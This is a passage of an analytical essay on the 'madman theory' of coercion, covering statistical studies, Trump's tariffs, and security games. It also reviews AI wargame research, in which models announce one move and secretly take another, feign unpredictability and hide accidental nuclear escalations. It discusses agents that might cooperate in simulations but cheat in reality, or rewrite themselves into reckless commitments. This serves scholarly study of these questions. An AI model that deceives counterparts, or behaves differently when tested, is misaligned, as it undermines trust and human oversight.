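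The British government wanted to accommodate Khrushchev by recognising East Germany and negotiating new terms of access. President Eisenhower thought that backing down would gravely damage America's position in the world, and he accepted the risk of war. Both governments saw some chance of war, but the Americans had more to lose by giving in. Khrushchev dropped his ultimatum in September 1959. Vice President Richard Nixon, who visited Moscow that July, was among the Americans who had decided that Khrushchev's rages were an act.

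McManus chose these leaders because they had clear reputations for different kinds of madness, and there are few others to choose from. She presents the cases as a check on whether her theory is plausible. They can't show how often each kind of reputation succeeds.

### Reputations for madness in the news

McManus's statistical study *Crazy Like a Fox?*, which has the same title as her later talk, covers many more leaders. She measured each leader's reputation in each year by how often news reports described him with words like "crazy", "insane" or "irrational". Most leaders score zero. Of the scores above zero, she counts the top 15 percent as strong reputations and the rest as slight ones. Saddam Hussein, Robert Mugabe and Kim Jong Il have strong reputations in several years, while Tony Blair and George W. Bush have slight ones. The highest score in any year belongs to Abdalá Bucaram, a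 president of Ecuador nicknamed "El Loco", so the measure also picks up eccentric behaviour that has little to do with war.

She first examines which leaders get into disputes. Each of her 62,384 observations covers one state's opportunity in a given year to start a military dispute with another by threatening, displaying or using force. A dispute began in about 0.7 percent of them. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were targets far more often than others. In her model, a leader's strong reputation raises a state's chance of being targeted by a particular rival that year from 0.7 percent to about 6 percent. Leaders with a slight reputation for madness were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets as leaders with none.

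In her second test, she examined whether the target responded with military action in 759 disputes, as happened in 42 percent of them. In her model, the chance of such a response rises from 42 percent to about 59 percent if the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. So these leaders did worse both at deterring challenges and at making others back down.

Leaders with a reputation for madness also resisted less when others started the dispute. In the model, a strong reputation of this kind lowers a targeted leader's chance of responding with military action from 42 percent to about 22 percent. On average, these leaders did not fight back as people indifferent to war would.

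In 2020 McManus corrected an error in how she had coded relative military power. The main results held, but the original article had found that a slight reputation for madness helped strong states in a dispute, and the corrected analysis found that it helps weak ones instead. This is the only clear benefit of seeming mad in the study, and it appears when the state that starts the dispute has less than about 40 percent of the two sides' combined military capabilities. The difference between weak and strong states is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it could easily be chance.

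### Why a strong reputation might backfire

McManus argues that a reputation for madness hurts leaders because they have trouble convincingly promising peace. If this is right, the reputation should do more harm to powerful leaders, since a powerful madman is more dangerous once he has won a concession. The corrected results fit this explanation for disputes that have already begun. When a strongly "mad" leader starts a dispute, his reputation increases resistance more if his state is the stronger one. But the reputation raises the risk of becoming a target most for weak leaders, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. McManus accepts that the support is mixed. A formal model she developed with Andrew Kydd gives the idea some backing. In their model, a state that loses little by fighting can have more trouble winning concessions peacefully, because its opponent expects to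 be attacked even if it concedes.

The finding about resistance is also less secure than the one about targets. Strongly "mad" leaders started only about 2 percent of the 759 disputes, or around 15. The effect loses statistical significance if she counts the top 20 percent of scores as strong, averages reputations over five or ten years, or ignores quoted words. It also disappears when she includes only disputes in which a side wanted to change the status quo, where a madman strategy would be most useful.

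By contrast, nearly all of McManus's alternative tests support the finding that strongly "mad" leaders become targets more often. It remains unclear whether their reputations or their actions are the cause. Journalists call a leader mad partly for actions such as invading a neighbour or building a weapon that frightens people, and other states might move against him for those actions whether or not they thought him mad. Of the 20 observations that influence this result most, 12 involve Saddam Hussein, nearly all from the decade after he invaded Kuwait.

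McManus tries to account for this by measuring reputations a year earlier and controlling for how many disputes each leader had recently started. But a count gives the invasion of Kuwait the same weight as a border skirmish. McManus's statistics therefore give good reason to doubt that being thought mad protects a leader, but they are weaker evidence that a leader with a clean record would provoke attacks just by acting strangely. An earlier analysis on a London School of Economics blog, LSE (2017), also found little support for the madman theory.

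### Benefits abroad and costs at home

An experiment can separate a leader's reputation from the leader's conduct by describing the same dispute to different people and changing only what they hear about the leader. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) found through five survey experiments that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, and concluded that earlier research had underestimated these benefits. Laboratory studies of negotiation, which McManus also cites, have found that people who show anger or change their mood unpredictably can win larger concessions.

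These results and McManus's statistics may both be right. Someone who reads about one crisis in a survey, or bargains once in a laboratory, has little reason to worry about the next demand, while a government that must deal with the same leader for years has more. Survey respondents also risk nothing by standing firm or giving way, so their answers are an uncertain guide to what ministers would do.

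Schwartz also found that seeming mad significantly hurts a leader at home. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* explains why this can weaken him abroad. Voters want competent leaders, so they disapprove of one who seems unstable. Foreign governments notice his falling support and wonder whether he can keep up the policy he is threatening. Nixon understood this problem, saying privately in 1973 that Americans would never have a madman as president because their system throws such people out.

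This helps to explain why Nixon designed the 1969 alert to be visible to Moscow but hidden from American voters. A dictator has less to fear from voters, so he might risk less by acting mad. But if everyone knows that a democratic leader would lose office for being mad, an opponent may take him more seriously when he acts that way in public. Which effect is larger probably varies from case to case.

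### Peace treaties with leaders thought mad

A state that fears a madman can ask him to sign a nonaggression pact instead of giving in or fighting. In data for 1986 to 2010, the predicted chance that two states sign such a pact in a given year is about 0.23 percent if neither leader has a reputation for madness on McManus's measure. It rises only to 0.29 percent when a leader has a slight reputation for madness, but to about 1 percent when he has a strong one. The effect is weaker when the two states are far apart or when the threatened state has many allies.

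The neighbours of a leader thought to be mad have an obvious reason to want a nonaggression pact with him. He may want one too, to escape isolation or to persuade others that his demands are extreme on only one issue, which is the kind of reputation McManus thinks most useful. Saudi Arabia signed a pact with Saddam Hussein in 1989, then joined the coalition against him after he invaded Kuwait the next year. Hitler signed pacts with Poland, Denmark and the Soviet Union and then attacked all three.

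These pacts are not successes for the madman strategy, because a mutual promise not to attack gives the feared leader none of the territory or money he may be demanding. Leaders with strong reputations for madness also sign more defence and consultation treaties, so they may be keener on treaties of every kind, or need them more. But the pacts suggest that states worry about the problem McManus identifies, and that some think even a doubtful promise is worth having.

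### Trump and the tariff disputes

Donald Trump has practised the strategy more openly than Nixon. In 2017 his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, planned to give South Korea 30 days to make concessions on a trade agreement. Trump told him to say instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". Two years later Trump said people had called his threats against North Korea crazy, and he credited those threats with getting its government to negotiate. North Korea held talks but kept its nuclear weapons.

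In April 2025, Trump announced steep tariffs on imports from most of the world. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the approach as "strategic uncertainty", a term he took from game theory. Large tariffs hurt the country that imposes them, as carrying out a nuclear threat would on a much larger scale, so other governments might doubt that a cautious president would keep them in place.

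Trump said that foreign governments were desperate to make a deal, and there was some truth in this. Responsible Statecraft reports that the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower their trade barriers, and that Britain made real but limited concessions. It says critics who see no value in the madman strategy somewhat overstate their case.

But Trump also paused the tariffs for 90 days before concluding any deals, saying that people were getting "a little bit afraid". In May he temporarily cut the tariff on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 percent without a specific, substantial concession in return. Investors began to joke that "Trump Always Chickens Out". Seitz and Talmadge infer that he was acquiring a reputation as a reckless president who still cares about costs, and an opponent can outwait a president like that.

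They use Canada to show the other weaknesses of the approach. Trump justified his tariffs on Canada at different times by citing its low defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade, so Canadian officials couldn't tell which concession would satisfy him. They had also given way before, when they agreed in his first term to renegotiate the North American trade agreement. In his second term he reopened the agreement he had negotiated. To a Canadian official deciding whether to give in again, s must have looked high. By the autumn of 2025 Trump had raised tariffs on Canada further and was refusing to meet its prime minister.

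The political scientist Drezner argues in *It's a Mad Mad Mad Madman's World* that Trump's madman act worked better on America's allies than on its adversaries in his first term, and that most foreign leaders now know his methods. It is hard to see why apparent madness would frighten allies more than adversaries. Bargaining power is a simpler explanation, because allies depend on American markets and protection. Seitz and Talmadge explain Britain's concessions this way. A calm president who threatened the same tariffs might have won as much, but nobody knows how Britain would have responded to one, so its concessions alone can't settle whether seeming mad helped Trump.

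Latham (2026) argues that part of the madman approach still works, but that volatility without clear objectives and visible limits does not. He thinks Nixon's version was built for a rigid world of rules, where departing from them stood out.

### The war with Iran and Russia's invasions

By April 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and commentators were asking whether Trump's unpredictability would frighten Tehran into accepting terms. In *Who the Madman Theory Is Really For*, the journalist Ghosh (2026) argued that the comparison with Nixon was aimed at Americans, not at Iran. If so, Iran's response is weak evidence of whether the strategy works. Calling erratic conduct a strategy may even undermine it. Hearing that the president is only pretending to be mad may reassure voters, but Iran's leaders can hear it too and may fear him less as a result.

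Supporters of the theory can point to wars that did not happen. Fair Observer's *Is Trump Just Pretending to Be Mad?* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* columnist Janan Ganesh's observation that Trump is the only American president elected this century under whom Russia has not launched a foreign invasion. Perhaps Vladimir Putin was less sure how Trump would react than how George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Joe Biden would.

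The pattern could also be luck. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. When Ganesh wrote, Trump had been president for a little over five of the previous 25 years. If the three invasions had come at random times in that period, there would be about a one in two chance that none fell during his presidency. His second term adds little to the case for deterrence, because Russia's army was already fighting in Ukraine when that term began.

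## How AI models behave when opponents seem irrational

Researchers can have AI models play the same crisis repeatedly and read the reasons the models give for each move. A real crisis happens only once, so nobody can test whether a calmer Khrushchev would have won more in the Berlin crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategy scholar Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

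On every turn, a model first judged how far it could trust its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action, which Payne calls its signal, and secretly chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same time, and on later turns each could see the other's recent signals and actions.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. They saw a description of each action but not the score Payne had given it. Surrender scored −95, the first use of a battlefield nuclear weapon 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the higher-scoring action usually gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning out more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model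 was told it was an accident.

### Gemini's use of unpredictability

Gemini wrote about unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and almost none for GPT-5.2. In one game, it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Payne connects this to Schelling's "rationality of irrationality".

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
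|---|---|---|---|
| Actions close to the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponents rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its signals not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Wins and losses against other models | 8–4 | 6–6 | 4–8 |

When Gemini didn't do what it had announced, it went further about as often as it held back, so an opponent that avoided provoking it couldn't count on restraint in return. McManus expects leaders who seem mad on every issue to fail for the same reason.

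Claude deceived its opponents more selectively. In the early, low-level stages of a crisis, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Once it turned to nuclear moves, it usually did more than it had announced. Gemini won one of its six games against Claude and three of its six against GPT-5.2. Payne concludes that Gemini's erratic style was less successful than Claude's approach. But a model exactly as good as its opponents would win four or fewer of 12 games about one time in five, so Gemini's record is only weak evidence that unpredictability hurt it.

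Gemini also didn't frighten any opponent into surrender. Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them in any game. Opponents could still become less aggressive, and they did so after one of the nine turns on which Gemini used nuclear weapons and the game continued. The same happened after one of 12 such turns for Claude and two of seven for GPT-5.2.

Seeming mad won AI models so little in Payne's game partly because of the rules. A model gained territory by choosing the more aggressive action, whether or not its opponent was afraid. In Acharya and Grillo's game-theory model, by contrast, a leader who feigns irrationality gains only when the other side gives way. Payne's game is therefore a poor test of whether a reputation for madness wins concessions.

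### A madman by instruction

Payne had also described the leader of State Beta as something of a madman. He told whichever model played Beta that its leader was "unpredictable", made decisions in an "intuitive with bravado" style, and was "ultimately calculating". Gemini, playing Beta, wrote that it used this style intentionally as a tool. Claude, playing Beta against a copy of itself, also planned to use its reputation for unpredictability to keep the opponent guessing.

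The briefing for the model playing the other side, State Alpha, described Beta's leader as "erratic" and his tolerance for risk as "dangerously high". On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 cited Gemini's "leadership profile" as a sign of erratic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance. Some of the distrust of Gemini may therefore have come from the briefing rather than from Gemini's actions.

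Payne answers that every model played both roles and kept its own style in each. Some transcripts support him. Playing Alpha in a game against itself, Gemini suffered an accidental escalation and decided to exploit the "madman" impression it assumed it had made. GPT-5.2 reasoned the same way after its own accident. But Payne does not report how often Gemini wrote about unpredictability in each role, so it is hard to tell how much of its madman strategy came from the model rather than the role.

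Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts suggested that the models consider telling their opponents about them, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents tended to treat accidents as deliberate. In the first-strike game, a peaceful country would want to clear up such a misunderstanding quickly, but some of Payne's models treated it as a chance to look more dangerous than they were.

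### Misjudging how an opponent thinks

GPT-5.2 once mistook a strategic opponent for a defective one, the kind of mistake Clifton worried about. Claude kept doing more than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", reasoning that Claude either did not foresee how its moves would look or could not control them. Payne thinks Claude was doing it on purpose, and GPT-5.2 lost the game badly.

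Across all its games, Claude went beyond its signal in 60 to 70 percent of its moves at the higher levels, far more often than accidents could explain. But GPT-5.2 made its judgement on the seventh turn, when it had seen only a few of these moves. Any single one could have been an accident, so the mistake was understandable.

Gemini made the opposite mistake by expecting too much caution from a rational opponent. Late in a game with a deadline, it reasoned that all-out nuclear war would be economic suicide for GPT-5.2 and concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. GPT-5.2 then chose a series of battlefield nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would not choose all-out war, but it wrongly inferred that GPT-5.2 would not use nuclear weapons at all. GPT-5.2 was losing with almost no time left, and Payne had told both sides that defeat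 would destroy their governments.

Gemini had also relied on GPT-5.2's record of backing down. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Past restraint is a poor guide to how a player will act in the last few turns, when it no longer has to think about its reputation in later turns. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the change in results.

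Earlier models' behavior seems to have depended less on who their opponents were. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that simulated a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than national security experts and did not meaningfully account for differences between opponents.

### Did threats and credibility backfire?

Payne reports that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. He counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent was less aggressive on the next turn after 77 of them (27 percent), and either escalated or stayed at the same level after the other 208. Because Payne combines these last two responses, his count shows that threats usually failed, but not how often they led to escalation.

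GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, and Payne says it consistently failed to back them with action. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects how opponents treated a model that bluffed. Claude carried out its warnings more reliably, yet opponents made a less aggressive move after only 29 percent of its 34 threats. Actual nuclear moves were no more effective than threats, with opponents de-escalating after 25 percent of the 268 moves that at least signalled nuclear use.

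Payne's claim that high mutual credibility speeds up conflict is based on the three games in which models played copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude, both with strong reputations for credibility, made their first nuclear move on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible, played for all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Two copies of Gemini, which had low credibility, made a nuclear move on turn 1, and their game ended on turn 9. The three pairs also played different scenarios.

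These games fit Payne's weaker claim that the effect of credibility depends on what others expect a player to do. Opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to hold back, and some attacked it for that reason. The games don't show that credibility speeds up conflict, which is Payne's stronger claim.

### What 21 games can show

The transcripts show that language models can reason about seeming mad and can mistake an opponent's strategy for a lack of control. They provide much less evidence of how often either would happen outside this game.

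League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got different results from Payne's in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the free choice of goals or of moves explains the difference. Still, much of the aggression that observers attribute to the models may come from instructions to win.

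Training may be another cause. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that models' training data contains much more about threats and resolve, including Schelling's work, than about de-escalation. Output that praises the uses of madness may simply repeat that material. League and Dawson saw a clear case of such repetition in some Napoleonic wargames, where the AI player running France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events in the game. Panda and Reddie treat games between models as evidence about the models, not about how human leaders would behave in a crisis.

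Nobody seems to have repeated Payne's tournament with later models, but newer ones also respond strongly to how a dispute is described. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the researchers primed them to think in terms of coercion, and emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation. Escalation in this study includes economic pressure and hostile rhetoric, so the results are not comparable with the nuclear strikes in Payne's tournament.

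Peaceful behaviour in a simulation would not be conclusive either. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot show that it is safe to use in a real crisis. For example, anyone who had seen only GPT-5.2's games without deadlines would have thought it harmless.

### Guessing how well others reason

A number-guessing game comes closer to isolating beliefs about an opponent's rationality than a crisis game, which mixes them with beliefs about the opponent's goals and strength. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess around 50 should choose well below that. A player who expects the others to realise this should go lower still, and if rationality is common knowledge, everyone chooses 0.

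In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played this game against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude, and expected them to be rational and cooperative. But both models, which were already old versions, had chosen 50, a number someone might pick without thinking about the other players.

The mistake was harmless in this game because any number below 50 wins if both opponents choose 50. A participant who chose 0 because they expected the models to reason well would still have won. In the Centipede game, a similar expectation about chess players cost students money.

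A similar test can measure what models believe about others, but only if the experimenter chooses the game carefully. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) has a model act as a human playing one round of a guessing game against one other human, where the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. With only two players, the lower number is always closer, so 0 can't lose whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses a higher number has failed to work out the game, and its choice is little evidence of what it thinks of humans.

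When three players each choose a number, the best choice depends on what the others will choose. An experimenter could change only the description of the opponents, for example from humans to other AI models. A model that chose 0 against AI models and 20 against humans would appear to treat the AI models as more reliable reasoners.

### Angry and desperate bargainers

Researchers have also instructed models to bargain in an unreasonable mood. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) compared negotiations between AI agents across five models, with buyers and sellers assigned different emotions. Angry buyers won larger concessions from sellers than happy buyers did, but they rarely reached a deal. Happy buyers closed the most deals.

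Anger saves a buyer money overall only if the better prices make up for the lost deals. Suppose a happy buyer closes 80 percent of negotiations and saves $20 on each completed deal, while an angry buyer closes only 30 percent and saves $40. The happy buyer saves an average of $16 per negotiation and the angry one $12, but anyone who looked only at completed deals would think anger had doubled the savings.

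These buyers were also closer to real irrational types than to strategic bargainers feigning anger, because the researchers told them to be angry but didn't tell them when to stop. A strategic buyer would try to calm down just before the seller walked away. The experiment therefore shows the disadvantage of staying angry throughout, and a model that could choose when to act angry might do better.

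*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) includes a "desperate" character who exaggerates hardship to win sympathy and may make unpredictable offers. In the study's examples, one buyer facing such a seller decides that the emotional appeal is a tactic, ignores it and makes a low offer. Another concludes that the seller really can't go any lower.

A selfish, rational buyer has a reason to offer a desperate seller less, even if the desperation is real, because someone who badly needs to sell will accept a worse price. Acting desperate therefore helps a seller only if the buyer is sympathetic or takes the desperation as evidence of a firm limit. Acting angry is less likely to lead to a worse offer, because anger suggests that the bargainer is willing to lose the deal.

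### Attackers who pretend to be careless

An opponent that learns from experience gives others a reason to mislead it. Computer scientists study this in Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a schedule of random patrols and an attacker studies it before choosing a target. According to *Beyond Best Response* (2026), these games became the standard model of defence after uses such as ARMOR, a patrol-planning system at Los Angeles International Airport.

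Suppose an airport has one guard for its passenger terminal and its fuel depot. The airport loses 10 from an attack on an unguarded terminal and 2 from an attack on an unguarded depot. The attacker gains 10 from either attack and nothing from attacking a guarded target. If the airport knows these payoffs, it guards the terminal slightly more than half the time. The attacker then prefers the depot and gains about 5 on average, while the airport loses about 1.

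However, the airport may not know what the attacker wants, and may try to find out by watching how he reacts to different schedules. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) models an attacker who responds by consistently behaving like someone with different goals. In the airport example, he could pretend to value the depot at only 2.5. To steer such a person away from the terminal, the airport has to guard it 80 percent of the time. The attacker then hits the depot, which doesn't give him away because the person he is imitating would do the same, and he gains 8 on average instead of 5.

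He could also imitate a less rational attacker who ignores the guard and chooses a target by tossing a coin. He loses almost nothing by doing this, because the guard is split almost evenly between the two targets and both are worth about 5 to him. An airport that expects future attacks to follow the same pattern will then guard the terminal all the time, since attacks there do the most damage. The attacker can then gain 10 by hitting the depot. Unlike the first deception, this one works only if he eventually stops pretending, because he would still average 5 if he kept tossing the coin.

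Tossing a coin is the extreme case of what economists call quantal response, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but not always. *Beyond Best Response* reports that the PROTECT system was the first to use this idea in real patrols. It makes sense to plan for attackers who make mistakes, because many do. But if the defender estimates how error-prone an attacker is from past attacks, the attacker can make a few minor mistakes on purpose to distort that estimate.

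A defender who expects to be manipulated can decide in advance how far to act on what it learns. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) develops policies for this, assuming that the attacker will choose what to let the defender learn. In randomly generated games, defenders who used these policies did significantly better than those who ignored the manipulation. The paper suggests that a defender facing manipulation can be rational to behave in a "boundedly rational" way. At the airport, this could mean keeping the guard's schedule unchanged after a long run of seemingly careless attacks. Guarding the terminal all the time is worthwhile only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the attacker really is careless, and attacks that a clever attacker would also have made are no reason to raise that estimate.

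Sometimes the defender's best policy lets an attacker gain by pretending. If the airport thinks there is more than a 15 percent chance that the attacker really cares mostly about the terminal, it should guard the terminal 80 percent of the time, even though an attacker who is pretending gains from this. Guarding the terminal less often would leave it too exposed to an attacker who is not pretending.

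The airport can also make it harder to profit from pretending to be careless. If it guards the terminal 90 percent of the time for a while, an attack there is worth only 1 to the attacker, compared with 9 for the depot. A truly careless attacker still chooses by coin toss, but a pretender who does the same gives up an average of 4 per attack, or 8 over two attacks. Fooling the airport gains him about 5 each time he attacks the depot afterwards. The deception is therefore worthwhile only if he can do so at least twice before the airport notices, or if the later attack is much bigger than the ones he used to build his reputation.

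## Whether AI agents could prove to each other that they are rational

AI agents might be able to read each other's code or examine copies of each other, whereas an airport has to judge an attacker by his attacks. Clifton gives this as a reason for optimism about conflict between advanced AI systems. The argument needs four premises: highly capable agents are rational, they can prove it, they have a reason to prove it, and the proof makes their rationality common knowledge. If all four are true, no agent needs to strike first at an opponent that might ignore threats, and none can win concessions by imitating such an opponent.

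### Rational but not reassuring

A capable agent may not be rational in every dispute. For example, a developer could build an agent that plans well but never accepts less than a fixed share. Training could also produce agents that are rational but prone to conflict. Clifton notes that if developers select agents for beating their opponents, an agent may do well by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's. Proof that such an agent was rational wouldn't reassure its counterparts, so a peaceful agent also has to prove something about its goals.

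In another way, a peaceful agent has less to prove. Anna needs to know that Ben will stop at the bridge, but not whether he calculates or follows a rule. Research on programs that read each other's code has mostly concerned this kind of assurance about what a program will do.

### What an agent could prove

A track record is the easiest evidence to get. A single concession shows that an agent is not the type that never concedes, but a record of restraint proves less. In Payne's simulations, for example, GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline but used nuclear weapons when a deadline was close.

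An outside tester could put an agent through far more crises than it would ever face in reality. An agent that attacks irrationally in 1 percent of crises would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tests, so passing all 300 is good evidence that an agent's rate is lower. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests. This works only if the agent can't tell a test from a real crisis. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, address the same problem in programs that simulate each other by hiding from each program how deep in the simulation it is. Otherwise, a program could cooperate in simulation and cheat in reality.

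Agents can sometimes read each other's code instead of testing each other's behavior. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate even in a single round, and neither player gains by switching to another program. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls such designs brittle because they depend on an exact match. Later programs cooperate whenever they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them, even if its code is different.

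No general method can work out what every possible program will do, as computer scientists have known since the 1930s. Agents can partly avoid this problem by using simple programs that are easy to check. But an advanced agent's behaviour may depend on billions of learned numbers, called weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents from different developers could find commitments in each other's weights unless the developers had planned for it.

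Clifton suggests that agents could let opponents inspect copies of them until the opponents were satisfied. An inspector could test a copy in hypothetical disputes and perhaps learn what it believes about the inspector, which would help reduce higher-order doubt. But the agent would still have to show that the copy matches the system that makes the real decisions, and that it won't change that system afterwards.

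Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni name three broader obstacles. Early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other's workings or design transparent successors. Becoming transparent may also take so much time and effort that an agent that tries it falls behind its rivals. And some agents may be so complex that others can learn whether they would fight only by running simulations that take a lot of computation. Progress in AI could remove the first obstacle, but limits on computation might remain however capable the agents became.

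### Why silence can look like guilt

Even if agents can prove that they are rational, they need a reason to do it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why they may have one, because it shows how others can come to assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Suppose a seller knows how many apples are in a closed box and can withhold information but cannot lie. If he says that there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven, he would have said at least seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number.

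The same reasoning, called unravelling, can apply to agents that want others to think them safe. Suppose three equally common kinds of agent have a 1, 10 and 50 percent chance of attacking irrationally. If all stay silent, a rival puts the chance at about 20 percent, so the safest kind has a reason to prove that its own chance is lower. Once it does, the average for the silent agents rises to 30 percent, and the middle kind has the same reason to prove its chance. Rivals can then infer that any agent still silent is of the most dangerous kind.

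*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) finds that buyers should be extremely sceptical of silence if communication costs nothing and they can detect that a seller is withholding something. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) shows that full disclosure breaks down when the listener isn't sure what the speaker knows.

Uncertainty about whether an agent can prove anything has a similar effect. If 95 of 100 agents are peaceful but only half of the peaceful ones can prove it, an agent's silence raises a rival's estimate that it is dangerous only from 5 to about 10 percent. A dangerous agent can then hide among the peaceful ones that have no way to prove they are peaceful.

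### When an agent would rather keep others guessing

Unravelling starts with whoever gains most from being known. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies people who never gain from being fully known, because a well-informed counterpart would offer them only the minimum they would accept. Their silence is therefore not a sure sign of something bad. A rational bargainer is often in this position. In Fearon's $100 example, an opponent who knows that Ben is rational and values war at $30 can offer him just $31.

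In Acharya and Grillo's simple game, A attacks and gets 3 if B knows it is irrational, but keeps the peace and gets 2 if B knows it is strategic. The irrational type therefore has an incentive to prove what it is. If every irrational A did so, B would know that an A that offered no proof was strategic and would retaliate if it attacked, so no strategic A would attack. But a type that follows a fixed rule may not respond to this incentive. With a 1 percent doubt about A's rationality and w at 1.1, if half of the irrational types proved their irrationality, the risk of war would fall only from 10 percent to 5 percent.

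A strategic A's willingness to prove its rationality depends on how much B doubts it. If the doubt is 1 percent, A averages 2 with or without the proof, and B gains from the proof, so a small payment from B would be enough. If the doubt is 20 percent, B surrenders to every attack, and a strategic A would lose 1 by giving the proof. But B would gain 2, so it could pay A 1.5 for the proof and a promise of peace, leaving A with 3.5 and B with 1.5. Both would do better than after an attack, although A would be profiting from B's fear. However, B won't pay before it sees the proof, and afterward it no longer needs to.

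### Disclosure with conditions attached

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) proposes that each agent commit to disclosing its private information only to an opponent that has committed to using it in an agreed way. In the paper's example, two countries are on the verge of war. Suppose, with numbers chosen here for illustration, that countries A and B dispute $100 and that war would cost each of them $10. B is either strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. B also has a vulnerable point in one of two places, and inspecting its army would reveal which.

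If A thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that B is strong, its best offer is just over $20. A strong B refuses and fights, which is worth $60 to B and $20 to A. If B admitted inspectors, A would offer it $60 but would also attack the weak point, which would cost B, say, $15. A strong B therefore prefers to keep its secrets and fight, even though it could prove its strength.

Suppose that a strong B will allow an inspection only if A first commits to giving it $70 and leaving the weak point alone. A gets $30 instead of $20, B gets $70 instead of $60, and there is no war. A weak B can't get the same terms, because the inspection would expose its weakness. If B could reveal its strength without revealing the weak point, it would not need this condition. AI agents may find it difficult to reveal only what they need to prove, since an agent that shows its whole decision procedure to prove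 its rationality may also reveal the lowest offer it would take.

Conditions like these can be circular, because each program checks what the other will do before it acts. Two programs that simulate each other might never finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by giving each program a small probability of cooperating without checking, which ends the chain of simulations. A program that cheats can exploit this, but if the probability is 1 percent, then by their formula the gain is at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

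In the 2023 version, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment. The copies would read each other's full code and report back only what both agents had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send anything else, the environment would delete its contents. They thought neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough for such schemes at the time.

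They prove that agents with these abilities always have an equilibrium without waste. Clifton concludes that such agents fail to disclose conditionally only because disclosure is infeasible. But agents could also disagree about the terms. In the example, any payment of between $60 and $80 to a strong B is better for both than war, but A might commit to offering $62 while B commits to demanding $78.

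### What the proof would leave open

An inspection creates common knowledge only if both sides know it took place and trust the result. If one side inspects the other secretly, as with the spy in Chadefaux's example, higher-order doubt remains and can still cause war. Agents that exchange copies openly would largely avoid this problem.

Even common knowledge of rationality doesn't guarantee peace in the first-strike game, because two rational sides will still attack if each expects the other to. The agents would also have to show each other that they don't intend to attack. Reading each other's decision rules could help them do this, provided neither has already committed to something worse.

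### Becoming irrational on purpose

Inspection can expose an agent that only pretends to be irrational. But a rational agent may be able to rewrite itself so that it really follows a reckless rule, or build a successor that does. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits Schelling with proposing in 1956 that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and benefit the person who makes it.

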